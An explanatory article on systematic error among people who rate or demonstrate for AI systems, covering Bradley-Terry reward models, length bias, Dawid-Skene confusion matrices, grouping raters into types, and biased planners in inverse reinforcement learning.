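# Types of systematic error among the people who give feedback to AI systems

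## How does a type of error differ from a level of noise?

Developers train chatbots and many other AI systems partly on human feedback. Demonstrators perform a task, and the system learns to imitate their recorded actions. Raters label, score or compare the system's outputs. Both groups make some mistakes at random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that the person tends to err in the same direction. For example, one rater favours long answers, another favours answers that agree with the user, and a demonstrator who plans only one step ahead misses every route that begins with a detour.

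A systematic error is a mistake in a predictable direction, so averaging repeated judgments does not remove it. A person's noise level is how often their choices depart at random from what they would choose on reflection. People who share a pattern of systematic error form an error type. Researchers in machine learning, crowdsourcing, experimental economics and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits) have built statistical models of such patterns. Some of these models estimate the pattern for each person, and others sort people into a few hidden types. Most AI training instead relies on a simpler model in which people differ, if at all, only in how noisy they are.

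### How comparisons become a reward model

Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual procedure. The system writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. From many such votes the developer fits a reward model, in practice a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives any answer a single numerical score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how votes arise.

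That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each get half the votes. An answer that leads by one point gets 73%, and one that leads by three points gets 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score changes no probability.

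To describe noise, researchers add a rationality parameter, beta:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]).

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows toward infinity the rater always picks the higher-scoring answer, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. A beta shared by all raters adds little information, because doubling it and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Beta becomes informative when each rater k has their own, βₖ. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues use this version in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023). They observe that almost all deployed systems still treat feedback as coming from one person with fixed noise, and that three well-known projects did so even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Their model lets beta vary between raters but assumes that all raters share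 one underlying set of scores.

Noise of this form also carries information. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rater who never errs and so always picks A over a slightly worse B. Those votes show which answer is better but not by how much. A somewhat noisier rater occasionally picks B, and one can work out that the gap is small from how often that happens. The inference holds only if the closeness of the answers causes the mistakes. If the rater picked B because it was longer, the same calculation would underestimate a large gap.

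### Two raters with the same beta

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs of answers and are right on 80, and the longer answer is better in 50 of the pairs. One rater's errors are scattered, with 10 in the pairs where the longer answer is better and 10 in the rest. The other rater is biased toward length and makes all 20 errors by choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better.

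| | Scattered rater | Length-biased rater |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 50 pairs where the longer answer is better | 10 | 0 |
| Errors in the 50 pairs where the shorter answer is better | 10 | 20 |
| Times the rater picks the longer answer | 50 | 70 |
| Best-fitting beta, if the better answer leads by one point in every pair | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Error rate of a majority of three such raters | 10.4% | 17.6%, or 20% if they err on the same pairs |
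| How often two such raters agree | 68% | 76%, or 100% if they err on the same pairs |

Both raters get the same beta because, when the scores are known and the gaps are equal, the fit depends only on the share of votes that were right. With 80% right, beta is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. No other value would capture an error that depends on answer length, because the formula treats two pairs with the same score gap alike, whichever answer is longer, and never gives the worse answer more than half the votes.

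The difference matters when a developer combines votes. If three scattered raters each err independently on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. Length-biased raters err on 40% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better, which make up half of all pairs. If their errors within that half are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 35.2% of those pairs, or 17.6% of all pairs. If they all err on the same pairs, the majority is wrong on 20% of all pairs, just as each rater is.

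When errors are independent, adding raters helps both groups, but it helps the scattered group more. A majority vote of five raters is wrong on 5.8% of pairs if their errors are scattered and on 15.9% if they are length-biased. Voting helps the length-biased panel only because each member is still right on most of the 50 pairs where the better answer is shorter. If each member erred on 30 of those pairs instead of 20, a majority of three would be wrong on 32.4% of all pairs, which is worse than one rater alone. Even when the majority is right, length still affects the vote shares. The better answer gets every vote when it is longer but only 60% when it is shorter, so a pooled reward model, one fitted to everyone's votes without regard to who cast them, can fit the votes better by giving points for length.

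As the last row of the table shows, length-biased raters agree with one another more than scattered raters do, even though they are wrong just as often. They would also repeat themselves more reliably, so a retest used for quality control measures noise but misses a stable bias. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries, then judged them again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time (73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones). A person who lands on their own usual side 80% of the time would repeat themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and a move to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so not every mismatch was a reversal. Still, there seems to be a good deal of noise within one person's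 judgments.

A model that can tell the two raters apart needs another term. One simple version is

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(βₖ[r(A) − r(B)] + θₖ[L(A) − L(B)]),

where L is 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter, and θₖ is rater k's leaning toward length. With β = 1, a quality gap of 1.39 and θ = 1, a rater is right 92% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% when the shorter one is. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias term of this kind for each rater while leaving the noise level the same for all. For tasks with a known right answer, a confusion matrix (the probabilities that a person gives each label when the true label is known) does a similar job.

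Researchers make the same distinction in work on demonstrations, where they apply the beta rule to actions and call it Boltzmann rationality. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on investors, distinguishes bounded behaviour, which produces random errors, from biased behaviour, which deviates systematically from the best choice. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that in some environments people's systematic deviations are so large that Boltzmann rationality predicts their actions no better than a random baseline.

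### Four sources of disagreement

Raters disagree because of noise, systematic error, different values or unclear instructions, and these causes are hard to tell apart. In one real example, two chatbots were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One gave 356 words of factors to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. If two raters preferred different answers, their recorded votes would be the same whichever cause was responsible. One rater may have misclicked. One may have been impressed by length and would, on reflection, have chosen the short answer. One may want detail and the other brevity. Or the instruction to choose the more helpful answer may have been unclear because it didn't specify whether the reader was in a hurry.

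The necklace pair comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, who examined two datasets of human comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Working from samples of these contested pairs, the researchers drew up ten causes in four classes:

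- **Task underspecification**, where both answers address a valid reading of the prompt: 20% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2.
- **Response style**, which covers verbosity (38% and 44%), format (20% and 32%), aesthetic taste (14% and 22%) and complexity (10% in both).
- **Refusals**, which covers disputes over safety, over what the system is able to do, over whether it should refuse at all, and over which of two refusals is better. That last cause appeared in 20% of contested MultiPref pairs and in none from HelpSteer2.
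- **Errors**, meaning mistakes in the answers themselves, which raters may miss or weigh differently: 14% and 24%.

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that style, complexity or underspecification influenced over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects "individual predilections" rather than annotator error.

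There is good evidence that disagreement is not all noise, but weaker evidence on the split between error and value. The taxonomy classifies how two answers differ, not why a rater voted as they did, so "verbosity" could reflect either a considered taste for detail or a reflex in favour of length. The selection rule also left out pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none, which are probably the noisiest pairs, judging by the retest figures above. The three researchers who applied the categories agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.59 and 0.58).

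Ferrara and colleagues counted how often the longer answer won in MultiPref when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the shorter one. It won about 73% of votes (log-odds of 0.99). So MultiPref's raters often disagree about length but favor longer answers on average. Any model of them has to include both a shared bias and each person's deviation from it.

Standard reward models barely distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models, tested them on 500 unseen examples from each dataset, and found similar score gaps on contested and agreed pairs. On MultiPref, using a small gap to identify contested pairs scored 0.458, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, as well as an average, reached 0.615.

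Unclear instructions are the hardest source of error to detect by retesting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency. Retests do catch cases where there was no opinion to measure. For example, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. According to *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), the usual overall agreement statistics also do not show whether low agreement comes from rater error, a subjective task or underspecified guidelines.

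Systematic error and noise can also occur together. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and they argue that a standard noise model is poorly suited to inconsistency that leans toward leniency. But some of that lean may be an effect of ordinary noise on a bounded scale. A person who answers at random averages around 50, so if careful raters average well above 50, randomness alone lowers scores.

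### When a leaning counts as an error

The 80-of-100 example assumed that someone knew which answer was better. Preference data don't include that information, so calling a vote an error requires a standard from outside the votes. Several answers can also be correct, which is why *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement", since it implies that the views involved can't all be right.

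That standard depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for; they may give evidence, about a fact or about what a community thinks; or they may hold authority, as a representative sample of the public with standing to decide how the system behaves. When raters extend the designers' judgment, the rater who chose the 356-word necklace answer was wrong if the designers would have picked the short reply, and they can overrule the vote. When votes are evidence of what the public likes, a taste for length is part of what the designers set out to measure. When raters hold authority, a sincere vote for the long answer helps decide how the system should behave, and the designers' disagreement does not make it a mistake.

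More data of the same kind will not supply the standard for deciding what counts as an error. If every rater favors longer answers by the same amount, the votes look exactly as they would if longer answers were really better. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this and call the choice of where to draw the line "a normative decision".

### A few types or a continuum

Once a standard is in place, analysts can describe a population of raters in two main ways. The first, a per-rater model, gives each person their own error parameters on a continuous scale, such as the θₖ above. It assumes that people differ in degree along dimensions the analyst has named in advance. Because most raters supply few votes, analysts often add partial pooling, which draws each person's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when that person has little data.

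A mixture model instead assumes that raters belong to a few hidden types. Each type has its own parameters, or its own complete set of scores, and the analyst infers each rater's type. Suppose half of all raters are scattered and half length-biased, as in the example, and a new rater errs on four of ten pairs in which the shorter answer is better. That record is 2.8 times as probable for a length-biased rater as for a scattered one, so the new rater is length-biased with probability 74%. The model assumes that members of a type differ only by chance. It can find patterns nobody named beforehand, but it will also split a smooth continuum into three types if the analyst sets the number of types to three.

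A model in which a rater's noise depends on the prompt falls between a model with a single beta and a full model of bias. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant beta with a function of the person's situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do the same for comparisons, giving each rater a separate beta for each category of prompt, so that someone can be reliable on music and erratic on economics. They fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, with raters clustered into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics. To fix the scale, they set every group's beta on one topic to 1. Fixing a single beta would have been enough, and fixing all 14 assumes that the groups are equally noisy on that topic.

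Their method for choosing which rater to ask about which prompt led to better predictions of held-out votes than choosing at random, but that comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the topic-specific betas. A topic-specific beta is also still a noise level. It could mimic the length-biased rater only if the categories separated pairs where the longer answer is better from pairs where the shorter answer is better, and sorting prompts by topic does not do that.

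## How are raters grouped by their mistakes when there is a right answer?

A confusion matrix can distinguish a harsh rater, who rejects too many good chatbot answers, from a lenient rater, who accepts too many bad ones, even if both are right 75% of the time. But an analyst needs the true labels to fill in the matrix by counting, and finding those labels is usually the reason for hiring raters.

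Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and each rater's error rates at the same time. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

The model treats each item's true label as unknown. Let π(k) be the share of items whose true label is k, and let θⱼ(k, l) be the probability that rater j gives label l when the true label is k. If yᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave to item i, the probability of all the observed labels, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write it, is

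P(labels) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ [π(k) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)].

The sum runs over the true labels an item might have. The inner product multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if they err independently. Dawid and Skene looked for the values that make the observed labels most probable, using expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, hold the matrices fixed and work out how probable each true label is for each item. The probability of label k is proportional to π(k) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).
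2. In the maximization step, hold those probabilities fixed and recount each rater's matrix, with every item counted toward each true label in proportion to its probability. The shares π(k) come from the same count.

A majority vote can supply the first guess at the labels. Take 20 chatbot answers and three raters, one harsh, one lenient and one with no leaning:

| Harsh | Lenient | Third | Number of answers | Majority | Probability of "good" after one round |
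|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | 4 | good | 99% |
| bad | good | good | 4 | good | 90% |
| good | bad | good | 1 | good | 90% |
| good | good | bad | 1 | good | 60% |
| bad | bad | good | 1 | bad | 40% |
| good | bad | bad | 1 | bad | 10% |
| bad | good | bad | 4 | bad | 10% |
| bad | bad | bad | 4 | bad | 1% |

The majority calls ten answers good and ten bad. The harsh rater agrees with the majority on 6 of the good answers and 9 of the bad ones. The lenient rater agrees on 9 of the good answers and 6 of the bad ones, so both are 75% accurate measured against the majority. The third rater agrees on 9 of each.

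The last column is calculated from those counts. When the harsh rater says "good", the odds that the answer is good rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. When the lenient rater says "good", they rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. In the fourth row, both say "good" and the third rater says "bad", which divides the odds by 9. The resulting odds are 6 × 2.25 / 9 = 1.5, or a 60% chance that the answer is good. A model that treated the first two raters as simply 75% accurate would multiply the odds by 3 for each of them and end up at 50%. If the harsh rater's vote had come from a second lenient rater instead, the chance would be 36%, even though two of the three raters said "good".

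Recounting with these probabilities lowers the harsh rater's estimated accuracy to 56% on good answers and 86% on bad ones. In the next round the answer in the fourth row drops to 49%, so the model's label now differs from the majority's. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", and here the estimates take many more rounds to approach a solution in which the third rater never errs and the harsh rater recognizes 50% of good answers and 80% of bad ones.

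Twenty answers are too few to show that a rater never makes mistakes. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and they prefer a Bayesian version. Its default settings act roughly as if each rater had already made eight judgments per true label and got 60% of them right. A rater who then judged ten out of ten good answers correctly would have an estimated accuracy of about 82% on good answers.

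An analyst can estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key by measuring how often they agree. If two raters each err at random, whatever the true label, they agree more often when both are accurate, but one agreement rate is not enough to work out each rater's accuracy. Three raters give three pairwise agreement rates, which is enough to solve for three accuracies. Didwania, Nair and Hemachandra (2022) use this method in *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* and note that the problem has no solution with only two sources of labels. Even with three, swapping "good" and "bad" throughout would fit the data equally well, so the analyst must also assume that raters do better than chance on average.

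### Sharing matrices when raters give few labels

A confusion matrix for two labels has two free entries, and one for five labels has 20. Few raters on a crowdsourcing platform give enough judgments for a reliable estimate of 20 entries. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) used a dataset in which people chose one of five labels for the sentiment of tweets about the weather. For the 300 tweets with known labels, 461 raters supplied 1,720 judgments, fewer than four each on average. Giving every rater a separate matrix would mean estimating 9,220 numbers from those 1,720 judgments.

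One solution is partial pooling. Pullin and colleagues describe a version of the Dawid-Skene model that draws all raters' matrices toward a single average. Venanzi and colleagues instead assumed that raters fall into a few groups. Their model, CommunityBCC, gives each group a matrix and each rater a slightly altered copy of their group's matrix. In a two-label task where a group is right 80% of the time, their settings imply that a typical member would be right between 78% and 82% of the time. Each fit uses a fixed number of groups, so the researchers fitted the model with different numbers and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values. Because of the averaging, extra groups lower the marginal likelihood unless they improve the fit enough.

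In two of the four datasets, raters compared two lists of search suggestions or two pages of search results and chose one side or "no preference". The model sorted the raters in each dataset into four groups. Two groups were accurate to different degrees. The third nearly always picked a side, and the fourth nearly always chose "no preference". For search results, these last two groups made up 81% of raters. In the third dataset, on weather tweets, the model put 91% of raters in one group and the rest in two small ones, a cautious group that leaned toward "neutral" or "not related to weather" and a decisive group that leaned toward "positive" or "negative". In the fourth dataset, on adult content, 99% of raters were in a single accurate group.

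Grouping helped most when labels were scarce. CommunityBCC's largest leads over the next best method were 8.4 percentage points on search results, 7.5 on search suggestions, 3.9 on adult content and 2.7 on tweets. When the methods used all the judgments on items with known labels, it was still ahead on tweets (88.6% against 86.0%) and adult content (97.6% against 96.4%). But a model with separate matrices did better on search suggestions (98.7% against 97.4%) and search results (72.0% against 71.1%), the two datasets with the most varied groups. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from pooling, whether or not the raters fall into distinct types.

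### Inferring the number of groups

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing*, Moreno, Teh and colleagues (2014) built two models that infer the number of groups along with the other unknowns. Both use a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. Before using a rater's labels, the model places that rater in an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or in a new group with probability proportional to a constant. The labels then shift those probabilities. With very little data, the prior keeps nearly everyone in one group, and the result is close to a majority vote.

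In the simpler model, everyone in a group has the same matrix. In the hierarchical model, each rater has their own matrix, and the matrices within a group only have to be similar. Moreno and colleagues tested both models on four datasets, each with two possible labels. Raters identified a bird's species, decided whether one sentence followed from another, judged whether a headline was positive or negative, or put two events in order.

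| | Birds | Sentences | Headlines | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 108 | 800 | 100 | 462 |
| Raters | 39 | 164 | 38 | 76 |
| Average labels per rater | 108 | 49 | 26 | 61 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 75.9% | 91.9% | 80.0% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy with a separate matrix for each rater | 89.8% | 92.9% | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy with identical matrices in a group | 88.9% | 93.1% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
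| Accuracy with similar matrices in a group | 88.9% | 93.1% | 89.0% | 94.4% |
| Average number of groups, identical matrices | 11.3 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Average number of groups, similar matrices | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The last three methods differ little in accuracy. On birds, separate matrices get one more image right out of 108 than grouping does. On sentences, grouping gets two more pairs right out of 800. Its largest gain is on headlines, at three or four items in 100. When the researchers deleted labels to imitate a project at an early stage, grouping became more useful on sentences and headlines but made little difference on birds and events. On headlines, separate matrices eventually became less accurate than a majority vote, while both grouping models remained more accurate than the vote.

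The number of groups changed much more. When all raters in a group had to share the same matrix, the model split the 39 bird raters into about 11 groups, some nearly the same, because it had no other way to represent small differences between people. If three raters recognize 70%, 80% and 90% of the birds of one species, no single matrix fits them all, and with enough labels the model will separate them. More data therefore tends to produce more groups, even if the raters haven't changed.

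The hierarchical model can keep those three raters together because it also estimates how much the members of a group vary. In a simulation with 200 raters drawn from three groups, it recovered all three when 82.5% of the labels were missing, while the simpler model found many more groups. But the smaller number of groups it found in real data also depends on how much variation the researchers expected within a group. At the average of their prior, the members of a group that is right 80% of the time would typically be right between about 68% and 92% of the time. If the researchers had expected less variation, the model would probably have produced more groups.

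On birds, the hierarchical model described four groups:

- Six experts were accurate on both species.
- Fourteen raters were good at recognizing Blue Grosbeaks but poor at recognizing Indigo Buntings.
- Thirteen labeled almost everything a grosbeak.
- Six labeled almost everything a bunting.

Moreno and colleagues call the last two groups spammers, which would make nearly half the raters spammers. The matrix alone is not enough to show this, because an honest beginner who thinks every blue bird is a grosbeak would have the same matrix as someone who clicks one button to get paid. The average of 3.3 groups also means some of the model's draws had fewer than four. In the other datasets, most raters were in one fairly accurate group (93% on sentences, 89% on headlines and 84% on events), and the small remaining groups mostly favored one label.

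### Types defined by thresholds

An analyst can also define the types in advance. *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, 2011) studied 155 people who had judged whether pages of digitized books were relevant to a topic. It grouped them by the share of their labels that were usable (not blank or "cannot judge"), their accuracy on pages with known labels, and their average time per batch of ten pages. The cutoffs were 60% for the first two measures and the median, 468 seconds, for time.

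| Type | Usable labels | Accuracy | Time | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | low | any | any | 37 |
| Sloppy | high | low | short | 29 |
| Incompetent | high | low | long | 22 |
| Competent | high | high | short | 25 |
| Diligent | high | high | long | 42 |

These types describe effort and skill, not the direction of a person's mistakes, so a harsh and a lenient rater who worked at the same speed would be the same type. The type assigned to each person is also unreliable. More than half of the raters completed only one batch, which contained an average of four or five pages with known labels. Someone who is right 70% of the time would, by chance, score below 60% on five pages in 16% of cases. Kazai and colleagues treat the types as approximations that help with analysis and attach no particular importance to any one person's label. Accuracy on the labels cannot show whether groups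 found by a statistical model are real divisions between people.

### When grouping helps

Grouping helps because a group's matrix, though slightly wrong for each member, draws on many more labels than any one member has supplied. Suppose members of a group typically differ from its average by 12 percentage points, as in the prior for the bird data, and the average is 80%. An estimate from one rater's own record has a typical error of 18 points after five items with a given true label and 6 points after 50. The group average is therefore more accurate up to about ten such items, and the rater's own record is more accurate after that. In practice the group average has a smaller advantage, because five labels may not show which group the rater belongs to.

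Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, derived a limit that applies to Dawid-Skene models with or without groups. It concerns the minimax error rate, which is the lowest error any method can guarantee in the worst case. With n items and K possible labels, they proved that

minimax error rate ≥ (R − log 2 / n) / (n log K).

The formula for R starts with the uncertainty about an item's true label before anyone rates it. For each rater, it then subtracts a measure of how differently that rater responds to items with different true labels. It subtracts nothing for a rater who responds the same way whatever the true label is.

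The theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate, so it does not show that grouping works or that any method can reach that rate. The bound is also very weak. R can never exceed log K, so the bound never rises above one item in n. With two equally common labels, just two raters who are each right 80% of the time make R negative, and the bound then rules out nothing. Imamura and colleagues still suggest using R to choose the number of groups. An analyst can calculate it from the estimated matrices without knowing any true labels, and in their experiments it tended to fall along with the actual error as they allowed more groups.

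The evidence that grouping helps comes from those experiments. In simulations with 100 raters, some honest and some adversarial, the original Dawid-Skene model did little better than chance when each rater labeled two or ten items, while a model with shared matrices stayed accurate. When each rater labeled 100 items, both models did well. The simulation gave grouping some advantage because the raters were in fact of two types.

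On real data, Imamura and colleagues report error rates of 6.75% with grouping and 7.62% without it on the sentence task, and 11.11% with grouping and 15.74% without it on the bird task. Missing labels can't explain the gain on the bird task, because every rater labeled every bird. But the gain doesn't show that groups were necessary. In Moreno and colleagues' tests on the same images, a Bayesian model with a separate matrix for each rater had an error rate of 10.2%, so a sensible prior helped at least as much as grouping on that dataset.

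Confusion matrices did less well in a broader comparison, *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019), which tested ten existing methods on 19 datasets, most with about five or more labels per item. Average accuracy was 82.0% for majority vote, 83.1% for Dawid-Skene and 82.9% for CommunityBCC. Neither confusion-matrix model's advantage over majority vote was statistically significant. Confusion matrices did well on three datasets where raters behaved very differently depending on the true label. They did worse where there were too few labels to estimate a full matrix or where some true labels were rare. Li and colleagues' own model, which gives each rater a single reliability score, averaged up to 83.5% and was the only one to beat majority vote at the study's strictest significance level. A project with plenty of labels from decent raters may therefore gain little accuracy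 from modeling error types, although the matrices can still show which instructions people misunderstand.

### What fails when raters share a bias

All these models assume that each item has one true label. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of deciding whether a picture shows someone in fashionable clothes. If the picture has no person in it, "yes" is wrong. If it does, people with different tastes can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A Dawid-Skene model will still treat one answer as true and the other as an error, so a group with unusual taste would look biased.

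The models also assume that a rater's chance of error depends only on the true label. In the bird data, this would mean that a blurred bunting is as easy to recognize as a clear one. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that this assumption makes the Dawid-Skene model miss important features of real ratings, and that AI systems trained on the resulting labels inherit the bias. Their alternative gives each item its own parameters, including its difficulty and how well it separates good raters from poor ones.

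Ignoring difficulty also undermines the assumption that raters err independently. If some pictures are blurred, raters will tend to make mistakes on the same ones, and their agreement will raise the model's estimate of their accuracy. A shared bias has the same effect. Suppose the raters in the earlier example, who were right on 80 of 100 pairs of chatbot answers, labelled each pair "first answer better" or "second answer better". Three raters with scattered errors agree with one another 68% of the time, and solving for their accuracy gives the correct figure of 80%. Three length-biased raters agree 76% of the time, which gives an estimate of 86%. If they all err on the same pairs, they always agree, and the estimate is 100%.

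Relabeling the votes can sometimes solve the problem. If the analyst records them as "longer answer better" and "shorter answer better", length bias becomes a leaning toward one label, which a confusion matrix can represent. Each biased rater is then right on every pair where the longer answer is better and on 60% of the others. If their remaining errors are independent, the Dawid-Skene model fits them exactly. But the analyst has to suspect length bias in advance, and relabeling doesn't help if the raters err on the same pairs. Their votes are then unanimous, and the best-fitting explanation is that all three are perfect and the shorter answer is better in 30 pairs instead of 50.

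Adding accurate raters may not correct this. Suppose two people who never err join three who share the same 20 length-biased mistakes. The model starts from a majority vote, so it treats the three biased raters' votes as correct. It then counts the two accurate raters as wrong for choosing the shorter answer in 20 of the 70 pairs where it has labeled the longer one as better. A model that groups raters could put these two together as people who share a type of error.

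To detect the problem, the analyst needs some items whose labels come from a source the raters did not influence. Venanzi and colleagues used trained expert judges for three of their datasets, and Kazai and colleagues used judgments from participants in a research evaluation. Comparing a rater's answers with these labels gives a direct count of the rater's errors and reveals the biased raters' 20 mistakes. This works only if the people who made the labels do not also favor longer answers.

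## Can different kinds of bias be learned from demonstrations?

The demonstrator's goal is usually what the developer wants to learn, so there is no known goal against which to check a demonstration for errors. A driver who takes a slow road may like the view or may not have noticed the faster road. An analyst needs to know something about the driver's goal to learn the driver's bias, and vice versa.

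Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers goals from recorded behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses it to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Most versions of IRL assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, perhaps with some Boltzmann noise. Researchers who replaced that assumption with a model of bias have had some success, but only when they also had information about goals or planning that the behaviour did not supply.

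### How a bias changes planning

An optimal planner scores each action a in each state s by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that shrinks later rewards. Value iteration finds the scores by starting them all at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. After h rounds, the scores include rewards up to h steps away.

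Changing one part of this calculation produces a biased planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated the first five biases in the table below. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used a wider range of biases, including the last two in the table.

| Bias | Change to the calculation | Typical behaviour |
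|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Stop after a few rounds, or lower γ | Ignores distant rewards |
| Overconfidence | Overstate the chance of the likeliest outcome | Takes short, risky routes |
| Underconfidence | Understate that chance | Makes long detours around unlikely dangers |
| Naive time-inconsistency | Discount the near future steeply and assume that one's later self will keep to the plan | Gives in to a small reward on the way |
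| Sophisticated time-inconsistency | Discount in the same way but foresee the change of mind | Takes a detour to avoid temptation |
| Optimism | Overstate the chance of good outcomes | Gambles on large rewards |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than gains | Avoids penalties at too high a cost |

For example, suppose a demonstrator at a fork can reach a reward of 1 by going one step left or a reward of 5 by going three steps right. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand route is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, so an optimal planner goes right. A myopic demonstrator who looks only two steps ahead doesn't see the larger reward and goes left. An analyst who assumes optimal planning will conclude that the distant reward is worth at most 1/0.81 = 1.23, while one who knows about the two-step limit will conclude only that the nearby reward is worth something. Allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem, because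 a demonstrator who goes left every time looks like someone with a strong preference for the left.

A time-inconsistent person's choices can change as a reward gets closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value. With k = 0.2, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (15.3 against 14.3). Thirty days later, an immediate $100 is worth more than $110 the next day (100 against 91.7), a reversal that a naive planner does not expect.

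### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a demonstrator using a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns R into behaviour. An analyst who observes behaviour π wants to find the right pair (p, R) among those for which p(R) = π. But every reward function belongs to such a pair, because some planner ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Watching the demonstrator for longer would not help, since the argument already assumes that the analyst knows what the demonstrator does in every state.

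Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then constructed three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. Applied to the demonstrator who goes left at the fork, they are:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward everywhere.** The planner goes left whatever the rewards are, and the demonstrator wants nothing.
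- **A greedy planner with a reward for each observed action.** The reward function gives 1 for whatever the demonstrator did in each state and 0 for anything else. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it goes left. The demonstrator is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they did.
- **An anti-greedy planner with a penalty for each observed action.** The reward function gives −1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The demonstrator gets everything wrong.

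A programmer can write any of these pairs as a description of the behaviour plus a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter than that description, since running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. A preference for simplicity therefore does not rule out the absurd pairs.

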